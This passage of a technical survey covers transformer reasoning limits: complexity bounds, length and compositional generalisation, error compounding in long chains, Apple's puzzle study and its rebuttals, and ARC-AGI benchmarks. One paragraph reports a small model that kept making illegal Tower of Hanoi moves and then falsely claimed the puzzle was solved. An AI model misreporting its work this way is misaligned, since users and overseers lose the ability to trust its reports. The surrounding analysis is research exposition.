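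TC0 is a fairly large class that includes long multiplication, so this theorem cannot explain why networks fail at multiplication. But TC0 probably excludes many problems whose steps depend on one another. Suppose someone swaps five cups around n times and asks where each one ended up. The obvious method is to update the arrangement after every swap, and most researchers believe that no circuit of constant depth and reasonable size can solve the problem. Solving systems of linear equations exactly and checking whether an arbitrary grammar generates a given sentence are probably outside TC0 too.

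The word "probably" is needed because nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than the classes these problems belong to. The limit also applies only to exact solutions for sufficiently long inputs, so a network may still track twenty swaps correctly. Within those bounds, the limit has held up. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, an August 2026 overview, finds that essentially all known results place transformers that answer immediately inside TC0.

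### What written steps add

The TC0 theorem does not apply to a model that reads its own output. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a model gains from writing different numbers of intermediate steps.

| Steps written for an input of length n | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Only problems solvable with about log n bits of memory |
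| About n | Everything a machine with finitely many states can track, such as the cups, and some harder problems |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. The token records the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To read the tape, the transformer adds up the earlier moves to find the machine's current position, then looks for the last symbol the machine wrote there. Merrill and Sabharwal set the weights by hand and used an idealised form of attention and a slightly altered normalisation step. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a related result for networks that store each number in a fixed number of bits. There too, written steps let a fixed number of layers solve inherently sequential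 problems.

TC0 limits how much a model can compute per token, but it doesn't limit what the model can eventually work out by reasoning at length. That reasoning can still require an impractical number of tokens. A method that takes n² steps needs a million written tokens for an input of 1,000 tokens. Calling a program takes far fewer, because the model only has to write the program, which then runs the loop.

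### Looking up one fact to find another

TC0 concerns very long inputs. In *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024) proved a numerical limit for a single attention layer. Suppose a prompt lists the mothers of n people, then the professions of n women, and ends by asking for the profession of John's mother. The layer must produce the answer at the position of the word "John".

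The proof divides the prompt among three people. Grace has the list of mothers, Faye has the list of professions, and Xavier has John's name and must give the answer. Faye does not know who John's mother is, so her message to Xavier has to cover every woman on her list. If there are also n possible professions, there are nⁿ possible lists, and it takes n log₂ n bits to say which one she has. An attention head does not send that much. It reduces Faye's whole list to a weighted sum of d numbers, plus one number for the total weight, each with p bits. With H heads, the layer must therefore make mistakes whenever

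$$H(d+1)p < n\log_2 n.$$

If R is the difference between the two sides, the error rate over random lists and questions is at least R/(3n log₂ n).

A layer with 12 heads, 64 numbers per head and 16 bits per number passes on 12 × 65 × 16 = 12,480 bits. A list of 1,000 women needs about 9,966 bits, so the theorem does not rule out success. A list of 4,096 women needs 49,152 bits, so the layer must be wrong at least about 25% of the time. With 96 heads of 128 numbers each, errors become unavoidable at about 14,400 women. The guaranteed minimum error rate never exceeds one third.

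The difficulty is that the position processing Faye's list does not yet have the name to look up. It is not really in combining two facts, since the proof gives Xavier the name of John's mother. A second layer removes this obstacle, because the first can find that John's mother is Helen and the second can then look up Helen. Writing "Helen" as an intermediate step or querying a database also works. In the failure that Wang and colleagues found, by contrast, the facts were in the weights and the upper layers had no copy of one of them. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) proves a similar limit for a single layer of a state-space model, a design that processes text by updating a running summary, so the limit is not unique to attention.

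Peng and colleagues also proved that, to follow a long chain of lookups, a single layer must write more steps as the function gains entries. However, the constant in their proof is so small that the proven minimum for the 12-head layer reaches ten steps only when the function has about 12 billion entries.

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) has the best result on multi-layer transformers that doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture. The task is a chain of L lookups, each of which needs the previous result. Chen, Peng and Wu proved that a transformer with L layers must grow as some power of the prompt length to solve it, while one with L + 1 layers can stay very small. A single-layer transformer can also solve it by writing out L steps.

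This shows that depth matters in principle, but the numbers are far from practical. The theorem applies when

$$Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}},$$

where n is now the length of the prompt in tokens. For two layers, the exponent is 1/256. If both layers were the size of the 12-head layer, the prompt would have to be longer than 10^1,000 tokens before the theorem ruled anything out. Nobody should cite it as a reason why an actual model with dozens of layers fails at a three-step question.

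### Which rules training finds

A network may be able to represent a rule that it never learns in training. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to predict which tasks a transformer will learn well enough to handle inputs longer than those it trained on. Zhou and colleagues wrote candidate solutions in RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. RASP-L has no loops. A program can compare two positions in the input or move one place forward or back, but it can't do other arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

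They conjecture that a transformer will probably generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length, and if the training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on longer inputs. They don't claim that the network's weights will resemble the program.

A small change to a copying task can determine whether a network handles longer inputs. To copy "a c d b", where no symbol repeats, a network can find the symbol it has just written in the original and output the one that follows. A short program can do this, and networks trained on sequences of up to 40 symbols copied sequences of 50 perfectly. When the sequences contained only two different symbols, the last symbol written occurred in many places, so the networks had to keep track of their exact position, and they failed on longer sequences.

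Networks also failed at parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. The natural method is a loop that goes through the string and flips the answer at each 1. On strings at least five symbols longer than any in training, networks did no better than chance.

Zhou and colleagues used the conjecture to fix some of the failures. For parity, they labelled the positions and had the network write the running answer after each one. In most training runs, the network then got strings of 50 symbols right if its training had included strings longer than 35. For addition, they labelled the digits and had the network write the answer backwards, so that each digit it wrote helped it work out the next carry. In most runs, networks trained on sums of more than 40 digits could then add 50-digit numbers, even when a carry ran through every digit. With the answer in the usual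 order, the networks failed on such sums until the training data included many more long carries.

Writing out intermediate steps can also lower accuracy. A scratchpad that looked natural to people had this effect on the task of finding the most common symbol in a string, because its steps had no short RASP-L program, although the original task did.

Some researchers doubt the link between short programs and learning. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a large network with random starting weights mixes many computations chaotically, so training may not easily find a short program even if one exists. Zhou and colleagues also did not define RASP-L precisely enough to prove that no RASP-L program exists for a given task.

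### A theorem about longer inputs

In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) formalised much of the conjecture. They used a language called C-RASP, whose programs count the positions that meet some condition, add and subtract the counts, and compare them. For example, a single C-RASP program can decide whether a string of any length has more ones than zeros by counting both and comparing the totals.

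Huang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program exists for parity, or for a task that seems even easier. In that task, a list of instructions for a light switch contains only "on", "off" and "wait", and the question is whether the light is on at the end. A person looks for the last instruction that isn't "wait". But any number of waits may follow it, and C-RASP can pick out positions only within a fixed distance or in a regular pattern.

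Their main theorem concerns an idealised learner that, for each length n, is given the right outputs for every input up to length n/2. Among the transformers that can read inputs up to length n and fit this data perfectly, it picks the simplest, or very nearly the simplest. The measure of simplicity includes the number of layers and heads, the size of the weights and the amount of attention between distant positions. If the task has a C-RASP program, then once n is large enough, the transformer it picks is right on every input up to length n.

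The proof works by elimination. Because a program exists, the measure of complexity stays below some ceiling, and only finitely many algorithms lie below it. Each wrong one makes a mistake at some input length. As n grows, the training data eventually include all those lengths, so only correct algorithms remain.

Real training differs from this because gradient descent may not find the simplest network, and no training set contains every input up to a given length. The theorem also covers only networks that encode positions in certain ways. Still, its predictions matched the results well when Huang and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. Of 17 simple formal languages, the transformers generalised on the 13 that have C-RASP programs and failed on the 4 that don't. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*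 (2026) reports the same pattern for training lengths up to 200 and test lengths up to 500. Older recurrent networks did well on all 17 languages, which is evidence that these failures come from the transformer design rather than from neural networks in general.

The theorem does not give the length at which success begins. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, proved that no general method can compute this length, even for C-RASP programs that correspond to two layers. A method does exist for transformers whose numbers have a fixed number of bits, but the required length can be exponentially large. A developer therefore can't conclude from success at 10,000 tokens that a model will succeed at 20,000 without knowing more about the task or the model. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) gives rates that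 involve both the number and the length of the training examples. According to its subtitle, a few long strings can beat many short ones. The paper assumes an idealised learner, and it is not yet known whether such methods can give realistic numbers.

Several methods get around these limits. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes a model that reuses the same layers as many times as the problem needs, which improved results on copying, parity and addition. Position labels like those of Zhou and colleagues also help, but longer inputs need more labels, and C-RASP assumes a fixed alphabet. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) extends C-RASP to C\*-RASP, which has a similar guarantee for growing vocabularies.

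A model with tools can write a short program that computes parity for a string of any length. The program should read the string directly from a file, because if the model has to copy the string into the program, it faces the copying problem again.

### When examples determine the answer

Even a perfect learner can fail if the data fit more than one answer. Zhao proved that examples from one region give no information about another unless an assumption connects the two. For new combinations, the usual assumption is that the answer is built from separate parts.

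Suppose a delivery price is a charge for size plus a charge for distance, with ten sizes and ten distances. A learner sees every size at distance y₀ and every distance at size x₀, which makes 19 examples. The other 81 prices follow from

$$f(x,y) = f(x,y_0) + f(x_0,y) - f(x_0,y_0).$$

If size and distance could interact in any way at all, the same 19 examples would determine none of the 81.

Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, proved a much more general version. The output must have the same form as in the toy robot example, with a function φ for each part and a function C that combines the results. The learner must know C but can learn the φs from examples. The training data must include every value of every part and show enough of each part's effect. In their test images, for example, one shape can cover another, so training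 must show the hidden shape with the other in different places until each of the hidden shape's pixels has been visible at least once. If the functions are also smooth, and the true and learned φs agree at one starting point, a learner that fits the training data perfectly is right on every combination.

Wiedemer and colleagues trained two networks to draw such images from descriptions of two shapes. In training, one shape varied while the other stayed almost fixed. They scored the networks by R², where 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than always drawing the average image. A network with no built-in division into parts scored 0.95 on familiar kinds of image and −0.50 over all combinations. A network that drew each shape separately and then combined them scored 0.96 and 0.95 on the same tests. Both had the same training data, so the difference came from building in how the parts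 combine. When some positions of a shape were missing from training, the second network failed at only those positions.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since one version of the network generalised without meeting them. They are also hard to check outside controlled experiments. *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (2025) could not show that its image generator met the condition on visible effects, so it offered no guarantee. For language, Wiedemer and colleagues point out that nobody knows C in advance, so a network would have to learn it.

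### Coverage and path ambiguity

A learner that doesn't know how the parts of an input combine can still notice which parts are interchangeable. Suppose "red square, 7" and "blue circle, 7" give the same output. If training includes "red square, 9" but not "blue circle, 9", the learner can guess that those two outputs match as well. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2026) defines the coverage of a training set as all the inputs that a chain of such substitutions can reach from a training example. A learner that relies only on substitution has no basis for an answer outside the coverage. A stricter version, k-coverage, allows a substitution only if the two parts have given the same output in at least k contexts and have never given different outputs in the same context.

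To test this, Chang and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on t = f₂(f₁(x₁, x₂), x₃), where f₁ and f₂ are random tables over 50 symbols, so the networks had no arithmetic or other regularity to exploit. With 5,000 training examples, coverage at k = 1 (one matching context) already included every test case made of familiar steps. But one matching context was not enough in practice. A network trained on 10,000 examples did much better on cases with more matching contexts, and it stayed at chance on cases outside the coverage no matter how long it trained.

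They also proved how much data such a learner needs. With n symbols, the number of examples must grow roughly as

$$N \sim n^{\,2.5-0.5/k}.$$

For k = 2, the exponent is 2.25, and the measured value was 2.26. At that rate, doubling the number of symbols requires almost five times as many examples. The measured exponent stayed between 2.13 and 2.28 as the networks grew from 68 million to 1.5 billion weights, so using larger networks did not slow the growth in the data needed.

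Training the network to write the intermediate results made its data requirement grow much more slowly with the number of symbols. For a chain of three steps, the exponent of that growth fell from 2.58 to 1.76. Ten times as many symbols would therefore require about 58 times as much data, compared with 380 times without the written steps.

Writing out intermediate steps helped less when one input affects the answer along two paths. For example, a parcel's weight and destination might determine its price zone, while the charge depends on the zone and, because of customs duty, on the destination again. Two parcels in the same zone are then interchangeable only if they also share a destination. Chang and colleagues call this path ambiguity. On a task of this form, their network fell short of full accuracy after standard training on 50,000 of about 61,000 possible combinations. After 36,000 passes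 through the data it reached 96%, but it had formed the equivalent of a separate internal representation of the zone for each destination. A network with 1.5 billion weights did not do significantly better. Writing out the intermediate result, which corresponds to the zone, raised accuracy but did not make it perfect.

One remedy might be to start a new call with only the zone, the destination and any other inputs still needed, so that the parcel's weight can't interfere with the final step.

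Chang and colleagues suggest that path ambiguity may partly explain why language models have had trouble with planning, where earlier choices continue to matter. This is a guess, because their tables were random, unlike real tasks. A learner can generalise beyond coverage by learning that the order of two inputs doesn't matter, or that the same operation occurs at several steps. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) studies a different case, in which the task itself is a new combination of familiar operations. It treats coverage as a matter of degree and extends its tests to pretrained models with up to 8 billion weights.

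A model can't work out an unseen entry in a random table by reasoning for longer, but it can get the entry from a tool that looks it up or runs an experiment, because the tool adds data.

### Training on written steps

Training data that include written steps as well as answers can also eliminate wrong rules, because fewer of the paired worlds in Zhao's proof then produce identical training data. *CoT Information* (2025) defines a measure of how much a worked example from the training distribution reveals about the right answers under a different test distribution.

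Suppose a wrong rule gives the right final answer on every training problem, but its steps differ from the correct ones in 1% of them. Final answers alone would never rule it out. After 1,000 worked examples, the chance that the rule still matches all of them is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. If its steps never differ on the training problems, worked examples can't rule it out either.

In *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, Yao, Ren and colleagues (2026) derive a bound on the generalisation error with one component for the training distribution and one for unfamiliar cases, based on how far the two distributions diverge. According to their analysis, a model trained only on answers fails on unfamiliar cases because the whole pattern was absent from its training data, while a model trained on written steps can assemble the pattern from skills it has already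 learned. In their experiments, training on written steps also sped up learning and tolerated some errors in the steps. The intermediate result appeared in earlier layers, which left later layers free for the next step.

This explanation assumes that the new problem breaks down into steps the model has learned. Chang's parcel-like task met that condition because every step in the test had occurred in training, but the network still made mistakes. Such a bound limits the gap between training and test error, but is useful only if the distributions are close enough for the limit to be small.

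## Whether step-by-step reasoning holds up as problems grow

Written steps extend what a transformer can compute, but every step is also a chance to make a mistake. If each of n steps fails with probability e, independently of the others, the chance that all of them succeed is

$$(1-e)^n.$$

In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Ten disks take at least 1,023 moves. A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right would therefore finish without a mistake only about 36% of the time.

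### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, then at New York University and Meta, used this formula to argue against language models in general. In *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) defined e as the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers, and concluded that models that write one token at a time are "doomed" and that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". If e is 1%, the chance of a fully correct answer halves every 69 tokens, which is less than a paragraph.

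The same formula can also support optimism. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned it around to give the number of steps that a model can complete with success rate s:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln(1-e)}.$$

Raising a model's accuracy from 99% to 99.9% per step looks like a small gain on a test of single steps, but it increases the length of task the model can complete half the time from 69 steps to 693. Ever smaller gains in accuracy per step can therefore produce exponential growth in the length of tasks a model can complete.

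Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that the formula makes three assumptions: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and no error is ever repaired. Suppose instead that a system in a wrong state returns to a right one with probability c at each step. Its chance of being right after n steps is

$$s_n = (1-e)\,s_{n-1} + c\,(1-s_{n-1}),$$

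which tends to c/(c + e) however long the task is. If e is 0.1% and c is 1%, the chance never falls below about 91%.

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which LeCun's slide cites, contains a bound with a similar recovery term. But Dziri and colleagues assumed c was much smaller than e, because a model working from a wrong intermediate result would reach a correct result only by luck. That assumption is reasonable for a model that never checks its earlier steps, but much less so when a compiler, a proof checker or the model itself examines the work. Miranda proposes fitting both formulas to the success rates of models paired with a checker, but the post reports no results.

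### Voting on every move

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used repeated sampling as a form of error correction. Their task was the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They made separate calls to a language model for each move, giving it only the general strategy, the current position and the previous move. For each move, their system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If errors are independent and only one wrong answer competes with the right one, the chance of completing all n moves is

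$$\left[1+\left(\frac{e}{1-e}\right)^{k}\right]^{-n}.$$

With an error rate of 1% per move, a lead of four votes would give about a 99% chance of completing the whole puzzle, compared with effectively zero without voting. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task needs only slightly more votes per move.

The system used GPT-4.1 mini, a fairly small model that does not reason at length before answering, and accepted an answer once it led by three votes. It made every move correctly. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or unusually long, because these were more likely to be wrong and sometimes led to the same mistake twice. Voting fails when a model consistently gives a wrong answer more often than the right one. One difficult move took 18 rounds of voting.

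Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step, so the experiment tested whether a model can carry out a plan, not whether it can find one. LeCun might also call the voting program a redesign, although it leaves the model unchanged. Still, the result shows that a model with a substantial error rate can be part of a system that produces a very long output with no errors.

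### Multiplication and school problems

The early evidence for LeCun's pessimism came from much weaker models. Dziri and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. They then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, and training it on written-out steps gave the same result. They also kept training GPT-3 long after its scores had levelled off, at a cost of $90,000, but saw no grokking.

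To find out what the model had learned, Dziri and colleagues drew each calculation as a graph of intermediate results. When the model answered correctly, parts of the graph had appeared in its training data much more often than when it answered incorrectly. They concluded that transformers match fragments of calculations from their training data without learning the general procedure. Some digits also require very little calculation, such as the last digit of 347 × 586, which depends only on 7 × 6. On four-digit by two-digit problems, a size absent from training, 82.3% of the correct answers had at least one mistake in their steps, which suggests that the model had not derived the answers from those steps.

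The link between correct answers and familiar fragments is only a correlation, and common fragments may simply be easier. The failure on larger numbers may also depend on how the researchers wrote out the steps, as it did for addition in Zhou and colleagues' experiments.

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) raised a similar suspicion about school word problems. It changed the names and numbers in the problems but kept the method of solution the same, and models' accuracy still changed. This was evidence that the models of the time relied partly on familiar wording and numbers.

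### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple asked whether models trained to reason at length had overcome these weaknesses. They used four puzzles whose size they could adjust, and a program checked every move. Three of the puzzles were the Tower of Hanoi, swapping two rows of checkers, and rearranging stacks of blocks. In the fourth, River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there.

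"The Illusion of Thinking" compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its reasoning mode, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. It also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond some size every model's accuracy fell to almost zero.

On the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, Claude's reasoning mode was nearly perfect with five disks, which take 31 moves. With eight or more disks, which take at least 255 moves, the solutions it tried while reasoning were almost never right. This decline is steeper than accumulating errors alone would produce. If its success rate with five disks was 95%, a constant error rate per move would still give it 66% with eight. Its first mistake also came after more than 100 moves with ten disks but before move 50 with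 twelve. With a constant error rate, the first mistake would come at about the same point in both.

Shojaee and colleagues found two other patterns that were hard to explain. As puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less reasoning, though they were mostly far below their output limits. Giving the models the full solution method in the prompt did not help, even though they then only had to follow it.

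Solution length was a poor guide to difficulty across puzzles. Claude failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, and typically made its first mistake after about four. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have had little training on them. This would fit the view that models depend heavily on familiarity with a problem.

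But some of the results count against LeCun's argument. On medium-sized puzzles, Claude usually tried wrong solutions first and reached the right one later in its reasoning, so it could recover from early errors, at least on puzzles of that size.

### Output limits, impossible puzzles and code

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days. Lawsen credited Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. The reply pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three, yet the Apple researchers had counted such cases as failures. This was a serious mistake, but it doesn't explain the failures with three pairs, a case that does have a solution.

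Lawsen also argued that models cut their answers short to avoid writing out huge lists of moves. One model stopped after writing that the pattern continues. The actual output limits cannot explain most of the collapse, because at about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit allows 12 or 13 disks, and eight disks need only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that the models misjudged the limit.

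When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though the trials were too few for firm conclusions. The method is a standard programming exercise, so the result is weak evidence that a model can reason about new problems. But it matters in practice, because a computer can run the program to produce all 32,767 moves without error.

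*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) reran two of the puzzles on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It asked for only a few moves at a time to avoid long outputs, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Two copies working together did worse and had trouble with as few as four disks. They often avoided illegal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal.

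River Crossing gave the opposite result. Once Dellibarda Varela and colleagues included only solvable cases, Gemini reliably handled 100 pairs with a boat for four. This takes a simple routine of 197 crossings, in which one pair ferries the others across one pair at a time. The hardest cases had only four or five pairs and a boat for three, where far fewer sequences of moves work. So the Apple researchers were right that something other than output limits caused trouble with the Tower of Hanoi, but their River Crossing results gave little evidence about how reasoning fails as puzzles grow.

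*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) breaks down the errors made by much smaller networks trained on the same four puzzles. When GPT-2 failed at familiar kinds of block puzzle, 81% of its failures were loops. On puzzles outside its training distribution, 91% of its failures were illegal moves. A simple program could detect either kind of error, although detecting a loop doesn't give the network a way out of it.

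### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues think that researchers have often mistaken failures to carry out a plan for failures to reason. They designed a task that needs no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary of common words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

Most of the models tested were almost perfect on the first turn. Without written reasoning, however, even the best, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. Larger models lasted longer, although the task required no extra knowledge.

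Accuracy also fell from turn to turn, partly because of the models' own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more wrong answers it contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even when the researchers scored only that turn's addition. A language model learns to continue text in the way it began, so a record full of errors makes further errors more likely. This violates the independence assumption in LeCun's formula in a way that makes matters worse.

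Larger models still showed the effect, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not. They were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because they did not refer back to their old answers while reasoning. Deleting the earlier turns from the prompt also helped models that did not reason. Meyerson and colleagues did something similar by giving each call only the current position.

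*BeyondBench* (2025) describes a small Qwen3 model that failed to detect its own error while solving the Tower of Hanoi with seven disks, which takes 127 moves. At move 23, it tried to put a disk on a smaller one. It generated illegal moves for another 40 steps, followed by a false statement that all the disks had reached the target peg.

Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3 could add no more than six when it answered directly, while the reasoning model R1 could add over 100. Among the leading models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 9,800 steps. But addition is a favourable case because a model can add the numbers in any order or in groups, whereas in many tasks each step needs the result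 of the one before.

Majority voting over whole answers improved the results only slightly. This is consistent with the success of Meyerson and colleagues, who voted on each move separately. When an answer contains thousands of steps, nearly every attempt contains an error, so there may be no correct answer to vote for.

### Longer routes on a map

The training data for Sinha's models was unknown, so their failures may have had several causes. Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, trained small transformers from scratch to find shortest routes on grid maps with some connections blocked. The networks first trained on random walks over all the maps to learn which places are connected. They then trained on shortest routes on only one map.

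On new maps, the networks found a shortest route more than 90% of the time when it was no longer than the routes in training. They had never trained on those maps' shortest routes, so this is clear evidence that they had learned something general. Accuracy fell sharply on longer routes, even on the training map.

Tong and colleagues split each longer route into two halves that were short enough to be familiar and tested the halves separately.

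| Length of route | Both halves right | Whole route right | Whole route right when both halves were |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 to 30 moves | 84.6% | 77.4% | 81.1% |
| 31 to 40 moves | 79.6% | 53.0% | 58.9% |

The first column of percentages fell slightly, as it would if errors accumulated. But most of the decline in accuracy came from routes that the network got wrong despite solving both halves. Willkomm and colleagues found the same kind of failure with chains of grammar rules. The random walks in the first stage of training were much longer than the test routes, so the networks didn't fail simply because they had never processed such long sequences.

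Tong and colleagues tried several remedies. Reinforcement learning made training more stable but never beat the best result from ordinary training on examples. Sampling ten routes and keeping the shortest raised accuracy at every length, but accuracy still fell as routes got longer. Adding some training examples slightly longer than the test routes did work. For routes of length 30, accuracy rose to nearly 90% when examples of length 32 or 34 made up about 1% of the training data. Many more examples of length 22 or 24 gave little benefit, and examples of length 80 made the results worse.

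Performance on new maps also depended on the kind of training data. Training on many different places helped more than training on many routes between the same places. Tong and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model on about 1,000 maths problems. Its accuracy in one category rose from 70% to 82% when the problems covered as many different sets of operations as possible, but only to 74% when they covered fewer sets with more problems for each. Developers who can't anticipate every problem can therefore still gain a lot from varied training data.

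The route experiment's main limitation is that the networks answered without reasoning first. They wrote only compass directions, so they had to work out their current position from all their previous moves. Writing the position after each move might help, as writing a running answer helped with parity, but Tong and colleagues did not test this.

### Whether chain of thought is a mirage

In August 2025, researchers at Arizona State University argued that chain of thought is a "mirage" that disappears outside the training distribution. They trained small networks from scratch on puzzles about shifting and rearranging letters. The networks' written steps often looked sensible but went wrong when the operations, length or format of the problem changed. Critics replied that such small networks may lack abilities that large models acquire from much broader training.

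The critics have a good case. Such an experiment can show that writing out steps does not guarantee generalisation, but Sinha's results show that doing so can increase the number of steps large models complete from a handful to hundreds or thousands. Sun, Hu and colleagues made a more moderate claim when they introduced OMEGA, a set of maths problems that differ from familiar ones in controlled ways. They argued that large reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 often rely on a narrow set of strategies and struggle when a problem needs a new way of thinking. This may have been true of those models, but the 2026 proofs of long-open problems make it hard to defend as a general limit.

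### What has changed by 2026

The large models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so the problem sizes at which they failed are out of date. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved large River Crossing puzzles within months of Apple's report, and an agent that can run code does not need to multiply long numbers or list Tower of Hanoi moves itself. GPT-6 Astra kept track of many moves in the ARC-AGI-3 games, but it did far better when the harness preserved its reasoning, so current models still need a reliable record of what they have done.

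Small transformers trained in 2026 still fail on longer problems when they answer directly, and no evidence shows that large models' error rate has reached zero. These errors matter less in programming and formal mathematics, where tests and proof checkers can catch many of them. But if a model misreads a client's instructions at the start of a long report, nothing may alert it to the mistake, and a vote among copies of the model won't help if they all make the same mistake.

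LeCun's formula is a reasonable approximation when nobody catches the errors, and it implies that high reliability is much harder to reach than a 50% success rate. By that formula, a model that completes 1,000-step tasks half the time would reach 99% success only on tasks of about 14 steps or fewer.

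## Performance on unfamiliar puzzles and open mathematical problems

Apple's puzzles came with their rules. Puzzles are more unfamiliar when the solver has to discover the rules, and the best-known tests of this kind are the ARC-AGI puzzles, which Chollet began in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns. In September 2026 an AI system exceeded the human baseline on the newest version. That year AI systems also proved famous mathematical conjectures, whose proofs can't have been in any training data because nobody had found them before.

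### Grid puzzles

An ARC-AGI-1 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. The same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then gets a new first grid and has two attempts to produce the second one exactly. If numbers stand for colours and 0 for an empty cell, a very easy task might give these two pairs:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0&0\\0&0&5\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\2&0&5\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0&4&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\to\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&4&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

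From top to bottom, the first column of the test grid has a 7, an empty cell and a 6. The third column has a 3 at the top. Coloured cells fall until they reach the bottom or another coloured cell, so in the answer the 7 rests on the 6 and the 3 is at the bottom of its column. Real tasks use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells.

ARC-AGI was designed to exclude memorisation. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025* that every task follows a different logic and assumes only what children usually know by the age of four, such as simple counting and the idea of an object. ARC Prize also keeps the official test tasks private. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but its tasks require deeper reasoning, such as applying several rules in sequence. People need about 300 seconds per task on average, compared with 30 for the first version.

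Language models that answered immediately scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020 and still only 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. Then OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained that version of o3 on the public puzzles, but the test used different ones.

### Games without instructions

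The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark that removes the worked examples too. It has 135 small games on a 64-by-64 grid. A player has up to five keys, an undo button and a mouse click, and has to work out what these controls do and what counts as winning. The board changes only when the player acts, so fast reactions don't help. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

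The designers tried to rule out easier routes to success. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar pictures, and random play should almost never solve a level after the first. The designers judged two games too similar if they found a single program that solved both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. The 110 private games also share few mechanics with the 25 public ones, so practice on the public games should help less than it did with the grid puzzles.

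A model's score on each level depends on how many actions it needs:

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

where a is the model's count and h is roughly the median count among people who finished the level. The score cannot rise much above 1, however few actions the model takes. Taking twice as many actions as the person earns 25%, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels also count for more. A model that finished only the first of five levels in every game, using about 3.7 times as many actions as the person, would score 0.5%.

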